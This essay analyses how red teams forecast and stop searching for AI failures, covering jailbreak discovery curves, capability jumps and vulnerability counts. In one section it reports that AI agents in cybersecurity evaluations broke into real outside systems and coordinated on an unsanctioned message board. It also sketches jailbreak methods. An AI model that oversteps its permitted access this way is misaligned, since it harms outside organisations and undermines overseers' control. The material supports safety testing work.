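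Failures can become rarer while developers keep changing a system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed 479 occasions when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% for Pony AI. Waymo's apparent decline of 2% a month could have been chance, and the rate for Zoox was flat. Growth models can therefore be useful for AI systems that developers retrain, but they require a record of how much people used each version. Pan and colleagues note that no such field record exists yet for language model agents.

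They recommend treating every retraining or change of policy as a repair and comparing the failure rate before and after it. A red team would retry its old findings after each update and search again in categories the update was not supposed to affect. Only the new search could reveal new faults, and without it the team cannot estimate α. Dalal and McIntosh showed in 1994 that a stopping rule can work while code is changing. Their live trial used a large system that gained a substantial amount of code during testing.

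### Vassilev's theorem

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has a more fundamental objection to the idea that a model has a fixed stock of faults. Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

It first shows that an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length has infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were only finitely many, an attacker could take the longest, put a harmless question about the weather in front of it and tell the model to ignore that question. The result would be a longer forbidden prompt, which is a contradiction.

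The main proof adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses the statement that every program able to print a certain forbidden prompt is longer than n bits, where n is a large number. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Suppose that a checker, which represents the guardrails, could verify a proof that no program shorter than n bits can print a particular prompt. A simple program could then search through all prompts and proofs and print the first prompt for which the checker accepted such a proof. The length of this program grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large n it is far shorter than n bits. It would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. For a large n, the checker can therefore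 never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev's proof alone does not establish the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any guardrails. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without verifying that statement. A guardrail that refused every prompt would stop every attack. The conclusion is more convincing for a system that also has to answer legitimate requests, but there it depends mainly on Vassilev's informal argument about language. People can hide a harmful purpose in a metaphor, a role play or an ambiguous sentence, and a finite set of rules is unlikely to anticipate every way of doing so.

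Even if the conclusion is right, it is about prompts rather than faults. The infinite set in the proof comes from padding a single prompt with irrelevant text, and any sensible tester would count all the padded versions as one finding. Real models also accept only a limited length of text, so the number of prompts that defeat them is finite. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case and points out that there are still far too many possible prompts to test. The stock is then fixed for any one version of the model, but its size is of no practical use.

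The theorem also doesn't establish how hard the remaining failures are to find. It applies equally to guardrails that fail on every second attempt and those that fail once in a billion. Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding failures, and that adding rules against newly discovered prompts makes attacks harder. In NIST's announcement of the result, he described the goal as reaching a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He expects this to require a search that continues after release.

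A cost-based stopping rule is compatible with all of this, because it allows testing to stop before the stock of faults reaches zero. But the rule needs estimates of how often the remaining failures will occur and what each will cost, and Vassilev's theorem provides neither.

### Narrow classes of failure

The premise that a model has a fixed stock of faults is easiest to defend when testers define a narrow class of failures in advance. The red team with three techniques and four topics can find at most 12 pairings, and it has found 11. If it freezes the model and keeps the same counting rule, the stock is finite by definition, and the team can find at most one more pairing.

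Larsen's results suggest that different classes of request should have separate curves. Under the stricter standard, which counts answers as inconsistent if fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, 89% of 112 requests for copyrighted material got inconsistent answers, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves the boundaries of copyright vague. A forecast for the two classes together could level off because the easy class was exhausted, even though the other still produced failures.

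The class also has to stay the same from one campaign to the next. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported results on a new, harder set of test conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. Harder tests are good for safety, but a team that adopted them halfway through a campaign would have to start a new curve.

A forecast for a narrow class of failures can justify ending the search in that class, but a release decision also depends on failures outside it. The red team can reasonably expect to find its twelfth pairing of technique and topic, a cipher used on the one remaining topic, and then nothing more. If someone thinks of a fourth technique the next day, there may be four new pairings that the team could not have predicted from the first 11.

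## What happens to the forecast when capability jumps

The red team's forecast can also fail if the model changes, because the second premise is that the target is stable. A deployed language model can change in at least five ways.

The most visible kind of capability jump is a new version. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 within eleven months, or about one every ten weeks, according to release dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI. A red team that records one count a week would get about ten observations of each version, a third of the 30 that the SAS manual recommends for fitting an ARIMA model.

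A developer can also give an existing model new tools. A model that could only write instructions for deleting a company's files can delete them itself once it has access to them. The developer can also let the model work longer on each task or use more computing power. These two changes matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step on their own. According to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what frontier agents can do, especially newer ones. Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

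The fifth change is better elicitation, meaning that people find better ways to draw out what the model could already do. This can happen without any action by the developer. A year after release, users may have learned to get far more out of the model even though its weights, the numbers learned in training, are the same.

Freezing the weights therefore doesn't satisfy the premise. If a red team lets an agent spend 10 million tokens on each attempt, its findings describe that agent, and a customer who pays for 100 million tokens may be using a more capable one. AISI's free tool optstop, which ends evaluations early once their estimates are precise enough, groups results by model and by settings such as the token budget. The data for a discovery curve need to be grouped the same way.

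### A rise just after the forecast

A lasting jump in capability can cause a structural break in the weekly counts, and differencing the earlier data does not protect the forecast against a later break. If the count moves to a new level after the forecast is made, the earlier data could not have shown that it would.

Suppose new findings per window rise by D just after the team makes its forecast, and stay at the higher level. After h windows, the forecast total is too low by hD. If the errors in different windows are independent, each with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the forecast total is σ√h. The mistake grows in proportion to h, but the interval that should contain it grows only with the square root of h. The expected total leaves the 95% interval when:

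hD > 1.96σ√h, or h > (1.96σ/D)²

With σ = 2 and D = 1, this happens at window 16, when the expected total is 16 findings above the forecast and the interval extends 15.7 on either side. Even then, the actual total has only about an even chance of lying outside the interval. The table gives the result for other values of D, with σ still at 2.

| Rise in findings per window (D) | Window at which the expected total leaves the interval | Extra findings by then |
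|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 31 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

Halving the size of a rise in the rate of findings quadruples the time before anyone notices it and doubles the number of extra findings in that time. With weekly windows and OpenAI's recent pace of releases, the company would on average have replaced the model about six weeks before a rise of one finding a week pushed the expected total outside the forecast interval.

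With a mean of zero, the forecast for the red team is 9 findings over 20 weeks, and the upper end of the interval is 16. One extra finding a week would raise the total to 29, well above the interval.

In *Forecasting Non-Stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), Clements and Hendry argued that shifts in the average level of a series are the main cause of serious forecast failures in economics, and explained why some models recover from a shift faster than others. Suppose the weekly count of findings has hovered around 2 and a new tool raises it to 6. An AR(1) model with a coefficient of 0.75 and a mean of 2 would forecast 5 for the next week, then 4.25, and so on towards 2, for a total of 52 over 20 weeks. If the count stays at 6, the true total is 120. A manager who trusted this model would see a forecast of falling findings every week.

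A random walk forecasts 120 as soon as it has the first count of 6. It would also forecast 120 if that 6 were a fluke, so it adjusts quickly to real breaks but overreacts to noise.

### Why tests for a break detect it late

Every test for a structural break needs data from after the break. If the team knows when the break might have happened, such as the day a new tool went live, it can compare the average count before and after. The Chow test makes this comparison for a whole model by fitting it separately to each period. In the example with σ = 2 and D = 1, and with a long record from before the change, a comparison at the usual 5% level has a 50% chance of detecting the rise after 16 windows and an 80% chance after 32.

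If the team doesn't know the date of the jump, it has to try every plausible date and look at the largest difference. The largest of many differences is often large by chance, so the threshold rises from about two standard errors to about three. The team then needs about 36 windows for an even chance of detecting the jump. Such searches also commonly skip dates in the last 15% of the record, where a recent jump would fall, because too few observations follow them.

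A more sensitive alarm would catch the rise sooner but would also produce more false alarms. If the team raised an alarm whenever one week's count exceeded the upper end of its forecast interval, it would catch the same rise after about 14 weeks on average and have a false alarm about every 40 weeks. If it raised one whenever the count was at least one standard deviation above the forecast, it would catch the rise after about three weeks on average and have a false alarm about every six.

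A past jump in the record can cause the model-selection software to choose the wrong model. A count that stays level, jumps once and stays level again has no single mean, so stationarity tests tend to indicate that it needs another round of differencing, as if it wandered all the time. Perron's *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989) shows how much this can matter. Economists had concluded that most long American economic series behaved much like random walks. When Perron allowed for a single break at the 1929 crash, 11 of 14 such series looked stable around a trend instead.

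A stopping rule ends data collection, a problem economists don't have. A red team that stops in week 6 will have no counts from weeks 7 to 22 to compare with its forecast, and the rise will show up only in user reports. The developer knows the date of the first four kinds of change and can start a new curve without waiting for a test, but better elicitation has no specific date.

### Failures with no history

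The forecast is even worse for a kind of failure that has never occurred. The series is all zeros, so ARIMA has no level, trend or errors to work with, and it forecasts zero for every future window, with an interval from zero to zero.

Several developers had such a failure in the summer of 2026. During cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer systems, some models got into real systems outside the test. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, in which about 700 agents coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned.

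The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which it published on July 30, described Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents spanned six of 141,006 evaluation runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had a 96% chance of missing all six.

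Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, that the first search had missed. It came to light only in August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

If Anthropic had kept a monthly count of such incidents, the record as of June 2026 would have shown zero for every month, and the zero for January would have been wrong. A zero in a discovery curve can mean that no incidents happened or that nobody looked for them. METR has asked AI companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. The Decoder, a news site, reported that METR had already documented dozens more across all the major companies.

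AISI had a similar experience in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. The two rates don't form a trend because the tasks and conditions differed. For example, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, while Anthropic's models had it only because of a misconfiguration. But a forecast of AISI's results based on the July rate would have been far too low.

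These failures had precursors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and to two tendencies in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model. A forecaster who counted every reckless action, instead of only break-ins, would have had earlier cases to base a forecast on. That forecast might have predicted more reckless actions, but it could not have predicted that a testing partner would leave a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet.

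### How fast capability is moving

Breaks matter because models are changing quickly. METR measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At that rate, time horizons would roughly double in the 16 weeks it took a rise of one finding a week to leave the forecast interval.

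Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has had one clear structural break. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the best score rose from 130 to about 137 that day. Epoch AI has found that the best scores have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. A forecaster who had extended the older trend from June 2024 would have expected a top score of about 142 two years later, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

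There may have been a second break since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above what the trend for reasoning models would have predicted before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

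Dating a break in a trend takes time, even with public data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best. On the fourth, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, a single line fitted best. Progress on that benchmark may not have sped up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break.

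### Whether smooth progress makes failures predictable

A defender of forecasting could reply that the capability index follows a straight line between breaks and that METR's time horizons grow at a fairly steady exponential rate. If capability is predictable, a developer could forecast the jumps and allow for them.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons of individual models were much less certain.

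The forecasts by Cotra, who works at METR, are a more ambiguous case. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra guessed 24. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Cotra then raised the guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but one surprising model is weak evidence of a break in the trend. METR reported 27 hours in November. That figure came from harder tasks, so it can't settle which guess was better, but the first may turn out to have been.

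The forecast still depends on which stretch of the past the forecaster uses. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over its whole record and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the first implies growth of about 3.6 times and the second about 17 times. Equal steps along a straight line on METR's chart can also differ greatly in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

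A single index also doesn't show which abilities changed. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A company that switched from Fable 5.1 to Astra would have gained two points overall but lost three in software engineering, and a red team's findings would depend on which abilities its attacks tested.

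The second half of the reply, from predictable capability to predictable failures, is weaker. In the statistical model behind Epoch AI's maths index, the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly is:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An improvement in ability makes a large difference to that chance when ability is near b, but almost none when it is far below b. Scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Claude Fable 5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The same two models are only about 12.5 points apart on the capabilities index.

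Suppose a model's odds of succeeding at a harmful act, such as breaking into an outside system, rise with capability as steeply as they did for those problems, and capability rises by 14 points a year. The odds then grow about tenfold every six months. In the table, the chance of success starts at 1 in 10,000, and a red team makes 100 attempts every six months.

| Month | Capability index | Chance per attempt | Expected harmful acts in 100 attempts |
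|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 6 | 157 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 12 | 164 | 1% | 1 |
| 18 | 171 | 10% | 10 |
| 24 | 178 | 54% | 54 |

Capability rises in a straight line throughout, but the team's counts would probably be about 0, 0, 1, 10 and 54. An ARIMA model fitted to the first three would forecast very low counts. The pace also matters a lot. If capability rose by only 6 points a year, the chance after two years would be about 0.6%.

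A forecaster could do better by tracking the odds of success, which grow as steadily as capability does. This requires measuring success rates of 0.1% or less, and at 0.1% a team would need about 5,000 attempts to see five successes. AISI built a related safeguard into optstop, which requires more data when a model's estimated success rate falls below 1%, because the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success. Teams can also break the harmful act into stages and test each one, since a model will usually manage some stages before it manages them all.

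A capability forecast covers only what a model can do. A harmful act also needs an opportunity, such as the misconfigured connection in Anthropic's incidents, and a model inclined to take it. Training can strengthen or weaken that inclination. When AISI replayed its test for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 had, though they said more often that they were being tested. A capability trend can help a developer decide when to start testing for a new kind of failure, but it can't predict how often that failure will happen.

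## How discovery counts depend on who is searching

The red team's effort may change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the team spent 120 hours attacking the model in the first week, then 90, 70, 50, 40 and 30 hours in the following weeks. Its counts of 12, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3 jailbreaks would then equal one for every ten hours in each week, with no sign that jailbreaks were getting harder to find. ARIMA would still forecast about nine more over 20 weeks, because it uses only the counts. If the team went back to 120 hours, it could expect to find 12 in the next week alone.

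The third premise, stable search, assumes that this problem does not occur. In 2026 that assumption failed on a much larger scale, in forecasts of how many software vulnerabilities would be published worldwide that year.

### The forecasts for 2026

A CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a numbered public record of a known security flaw. Hundreds of organisations are authorised to issue the numbers, including software makers and security firms. The running total of CVEs is roughly a discovery curve for the world's software. It is unlikely to level off, because programmers keep writing new code.

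FIRST, a non-profit association of security teams, forecasts the total number of CVEs each year. In February it forecast a median of 59,427 for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST had some reason for confidence, since its 2025 forecast was off by only 7.48%.

A second February figure, 43,757, is the sum of a month-by-month projection that Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of FIRST's forecasts, compared in May with the actual counts. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, calls this figure FIRST's forecast and does not mention the median of 59,427, so the two probably came from different models. Organisations published 20,293 CVEs from January to April, which was 46% more than the 13,873 in the monthly projection but only 2% more than the roughly 19,800 the median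 implies if it is spread evenly over the year. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported the 46% next to the median, which makes the median look much worse than it was at that point.

The June revision to about 66,000 came from exponential smoothing, a close relative of ARIMA. In its simplest form, the method keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and updates it with each new count:

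level(t) = α·x(t) + (1 − α)·level(t−1)

Here x(t) is the latest count, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gets. With an α of 0.3, an old level of 100 and a count of 150 today give a new level of 115, which becomes the forecast for every future day. An ARIMA model of the same counts gives identical forecasts if it has one round of differencing, no constant and a single moving-average coefficient equal to α − 1. Other versions of exponential smoothing add a trend or a seasonal pattern. Gamblin had meant to use a program that chooses an ARIMA model automatically, but it would not run on the installed version of Python.

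| Point in 2026 | CVEs published so far | Forecast for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of April | 20,293 | 13,873 by then (monthly projection) |
| End of August | 57,883 | About 42,400 by then (June revision) |
| Late September | More than 67,000 | About 66,000 for the whole year (June revision) |
| 14 November | 97,664 | 96,000 for the whole year (September projection) |
| 25 November | 108,122 | 117,673 for the whole year (top of FIRST's February interval) |

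The August count is from Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reported the September count, which came from CISA, and the projection of 96,000. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) took the mid-November count from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which listed 48,150 for all of 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) put the total above 100,000 by 18 November. *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) took the latest figure from another tracker, cve.tools.

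These trackers count slightly differently. For January, Gamblin reports 4,283 CVEs and Google reports 5,045. The cve.tools total also seems high, because its 125% rise implies about 48,000 CVEs by the same date in 2025, nearly as many as CVE.ICU reports for that entire year. But differences of 10% or 20% are too small to make the forecasts accurate.

The revision did worse than the projection it replaced. It forecast about 22,100 CVEs from May to August, but organisations published about 37,600, 70% more. Gamblin had warned that the model assumed current publishing habits would continue, but the warning was that the total could be lower than forecast if the organisations behind the spring rise ran out of old flaws to catalogue.

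### Two organisations with a backlog

Most of the spring excess came from two organisations publishing more CVEs, and had little to do with anyone finding new flaws. GitHub, the code-hosting company, published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. It had expanded the team that publishes them and was giving CVE numbers to flaws that already had public advisories on its site. VulnCheck, a security firm that numbers flaws no other organisation has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Gamblin attributes the excess "almost entirely" to these two increases, but together they total just over 4,300, about two thirds of the 6,420 CVEs above the projection.

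Other publishers' counts fell. Patchstack, which covers plugins for the website software WordPress, published 1,828 CVEs in those four months, down 43% from 3,219 a year earlier. Someone forecasting from Patchstack's records alone might have concluded that WordPress plugins were running out of flaws. Gamblin's data can't rule that out, but they show how much a count can move when one organisation publishes more or less.

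Organisations also publish CVEs in batches. On 25 March they published 619, more than half of them from Patchstack, Apple and the maintainers of the Linux kernel. Only 8% of the spring's CVEs appeared at weekends. This noise mostly averages out over a month, but the effect of a change in who is cataloguing does not.

### How much of the rise came from AI

In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the rise in CVEs mostly to AI tools. Gamblin's breakdown contradicts that for the spring, when flaws found by AI made up less than 1% of the total.

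The share grew, but it is uncertain by how much. VulnCheck attributed 1,061 CVEs to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is roughly 3% of the CVEs published in those months. Cornelißen reports that by 9 November VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs, or about 0.5% of the year's total.

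Those are minimum figures. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines the records up to August, but coverage of the study gives no overall share for AI. Markovic (2026) explains in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the public data undercount AI's finds because CVE records have no standard tag for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without requesting a number. Many finds are also counted late or never. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software with its models, but VulnCheck could match only 126 published CVEs to them by mid-year.

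Indirect evidence suggests that AI played a much larger role from the summer onwards. Epoch AI counted only serious flaws published by a fixed list of 21 well-known organisations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla, which removes most of the effect of new cataloguers. Before April, when Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, these organisations had never published more than about 490 serious flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI attributes some of the increase to flaws becoming easier to find and notes that more people may also have been looking.

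Vulnerability reports on GitHub rose fourfold in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people reporting them more than doubled, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026). The average person therefore filed more reports, though less than twice as many. AI tools may have caused both changes by bringing in new searchers and making each one faster. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster, because neither change was in the data from earlier years.

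AI also changed which flaws turned up. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this difference largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning broadly (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). The difference therefore need not mean that AI is better at finding dangerous flaws.

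### What a flat curve would have measured

Many of these flaws were old. The GitHub backlog consisted of already known flaws, so the count rose without any discovery. Firefox is a better parallel to a red team. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148 of the browser, and that a newer model found 271 more, all in old code, that Mozilla fixed in version 150. People had been searching Firefox for more than 20 years. Mozilla had published 73 CVEs in the first four months of 2025, and extending that rate would have given a forecast of about 73 for the same months of 2026. That would have been a fair estimate of what the existing searchers were going to find, but not of the hundreds of flaws already in the code.

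APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a summary of FIRST's June update, describes the change as "looking in places we largely ignored before". Red teams also start looking in new places whenever they hire a specialist or get a better attack model. Many now use AI models to generate attacks, so their searching ability can jump with each new release, as the Firefox totals did. A flat curve for last year's attacker is therefore weak evidence about what next year's will find.

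A team can guard against part of this by recording the hours it spends testing. In the example at the start of this section, the count fell by three quarters while findings per hour stayed the same, so tracking the hourly rate would have exposed the problem. But testers with a better tool can find more in an hour, so a steady rate can mean that they are improving about as fast as the jailbreaks are getting harder to find.

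A better check before ending a testing campaign is to bring in searchers who work differently and see how many new jailbreaks they find. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the two teams' findings to estimate the total number of jailbreaks. If the first team has found 40 and a second team finds 10, of which 8 are already known, the estimated total is 40 × 10/8, or 50. If only 2 are already known, the estimate is 200. In either case, both teams could have seen the same decline in new discoveries. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. In practice both teams usually find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The check can still show that discoveries have levelled off while many jailbreaks remain unfound, and it takes perhaps a week's work.

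### Was the February forecast really wrong?

In FIRST's defense, 59,427 was only its median forecast. Its interval contained 100,000, and it said in February that between 70,000 and 100,000 CVEs were entirely possible. According to an article on longform.social, FIRST deliberately widened its intervals to help security teams plan for a range of outcomes. The top of the interval is 1.98 times the median and the bottom is the median divided by 1.98, so in effect FIRST forecast the total to within a factor of two. This symmetry suggests that its probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If so, FIRST gave about a one-in-ten chance of 100,000 or more CVEs.

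That forecast is respectable, and far better than the narrower projections that followed it, but it may still be too narrow. On CVE.ICU's count, organisations could publish only about 425 CVEs a day from mid-November to the end of December without passing the upper limit of 117,673. They had averaged about 530 a day since the end of August. On the higher cve.tools count, the daily limit would be even lower.

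A wide interval is also less of a burden on a stopping rule than it sounds. Suppose the red team's manager allowed for twice as many findings as forecast and stopped only when that doubled figure was low enough. With findings falling by a quarter a week, this would add about two and a half weeks of testing, or roughly $100,000, which is a small expense for a release decision. But it would only cover an error of up to a factor of two, and the jump from 22 to 271 flaws in Firefox was a factor of 12.

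### Volume and burden

Gamblin's other defence is that "volume is not burden", meaning that most of the extra CVEs make little difference to the people who protect computers. Gamblin counted a CVE as needing action if it was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, or if a standard scoring system gave it more than a 10% chance of being exploited. Only 47 of the 7,773 CVEs that Gamblin expected GitHub to publish from May to December would meet that test. In the update, Gamblin attributes this forecast to the same ARIMA program that is elsewhere described there as unavailable, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

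Later data support the general point. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, found that CVEs had risen 105% in a year by the end of September, while additions to CISA's catalogue had risen 37%. According to VulnCheck figures reported by The Next Web, published CVEs grew 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while known exploited ones grew 10%. VulnCheck was responsible for some of the extra CVEs, but its result agrees with Rosendahl's.

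The burden did grow, though. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. The number it rated high risk rose from 28 to 75. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) puts the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Even at 80 days, attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws published in the summer, so the share they exploit will probably rise.

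Counts of exploited flaws also depend on who is looking. Google counted 141 over eight months, about a fifth of the 674 that Zero Day Clock counted for the same period by combining several catalogues. Part of the gap arises because Zero Day Clock dates each flaw from the day a catalogue first listed it, which may be long after the attack.

Gamblin's argument is reassuring for security teams facing many more CVEs, but it is a problem for a stopping rule. If the count can double while the danger rises much less, the count is a poor measure of danger, whether it rises or falls. A red team whose findings drop from 12 a week to 3 may have stopped finding trivial jailbreaks but kept finding serious ones at the same rate. The manager would have to count the serious ones separately, and those counts would be smaller and harder to forecast.

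### Counting AI incidents

A developer that wants to keep a model in service might forecast harm directly, from public records of AI incidents. Two of the main records collect cases differently. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, relies on people to submit cases, usually with links to news reports. Its editors decide whether each submission describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that is largely automated. Its software scans the news, picks out articles about harm or possible harm from AI, and groups those that seem to be about the same event.

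Both records depend heavily on journalists. If a chatbot gives a patient bad advice and nobody connects it with what happened next, neither record will include the case. The number of incidents they include depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and what share of the harm reaches the press.

Suppose people give AI systems a billion tasks in one year, one task in a million causes harm, and a tenth of the harmful cases are reported. That makes 100 recorded incidents. The next year, use doubles and the rate of harm stays the same, but editors have tired of the subject and only 4% of harmful cases are reported. The count falls to 80, although the amount of harm has doubled. The count can also rise while harm falls, if reporters look for similar cases after a scandal or a new law requires companies to report incidents.

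Dividing the number of reported incidents by how much the models are used would help, as it does for self-driving cars. AI companies know how many tasks their models handle, but the public records do not include those figures. Even a correct rate of reported incidents would vary with press attention.

Reporting delays also make the newest months look safest. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, and a database records 50% of them in the same month, 30% in the next and 20% in the month after. At the end of June, a count by date of occurrence will show 100 incidents for April, 80 for May and 50 for June. An ARIMA model could easily extend that decline, and a manager waiting for a low forecast would then get one every month without any improvement in the AI model.

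If the pattern of delays is known and stable, the counts are easy to correct. Dividing May's count by 0.8 and June's by 0.5 gives 100 for each. But the pattern is rarely stable for the most serious incidents. Anthropic's break-in from January 2026 was discovered in August, and no correction based on the usual delay would have added it to January's count. Sorting incidents by report date removes the false decline, but then a batch of old cases disclosed together, like Anthropic's first three in July, looks like a sudden deterioration.

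## Hostile users and models that recognise tests

The fourth premise, that users run into failures the way testers do, is roughly true of an app. But some users of a language model want it to fail and keep trying long after an ordinary user would give up. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently with a tester than with a user.

### One success in a thousand attempts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who asks once, out of curiosity, has a 0.1% chance of getting that answer. Someone who wants it can keep asking. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

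1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 99% in 5,000. A team that makes only 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none.

Testers who can't run thousands of attempts have to extrapolate. The simplest method is to put the success rate from 100 attempts into the formula. In this example, 90% of testers would see no successes and predict no risk, however long an attacker tried. Nearly all the others would see one success, estimate p at 1% and predict that at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The average prediction for 1,000 attempts would be a little under 10%, when the true figure is 63%.

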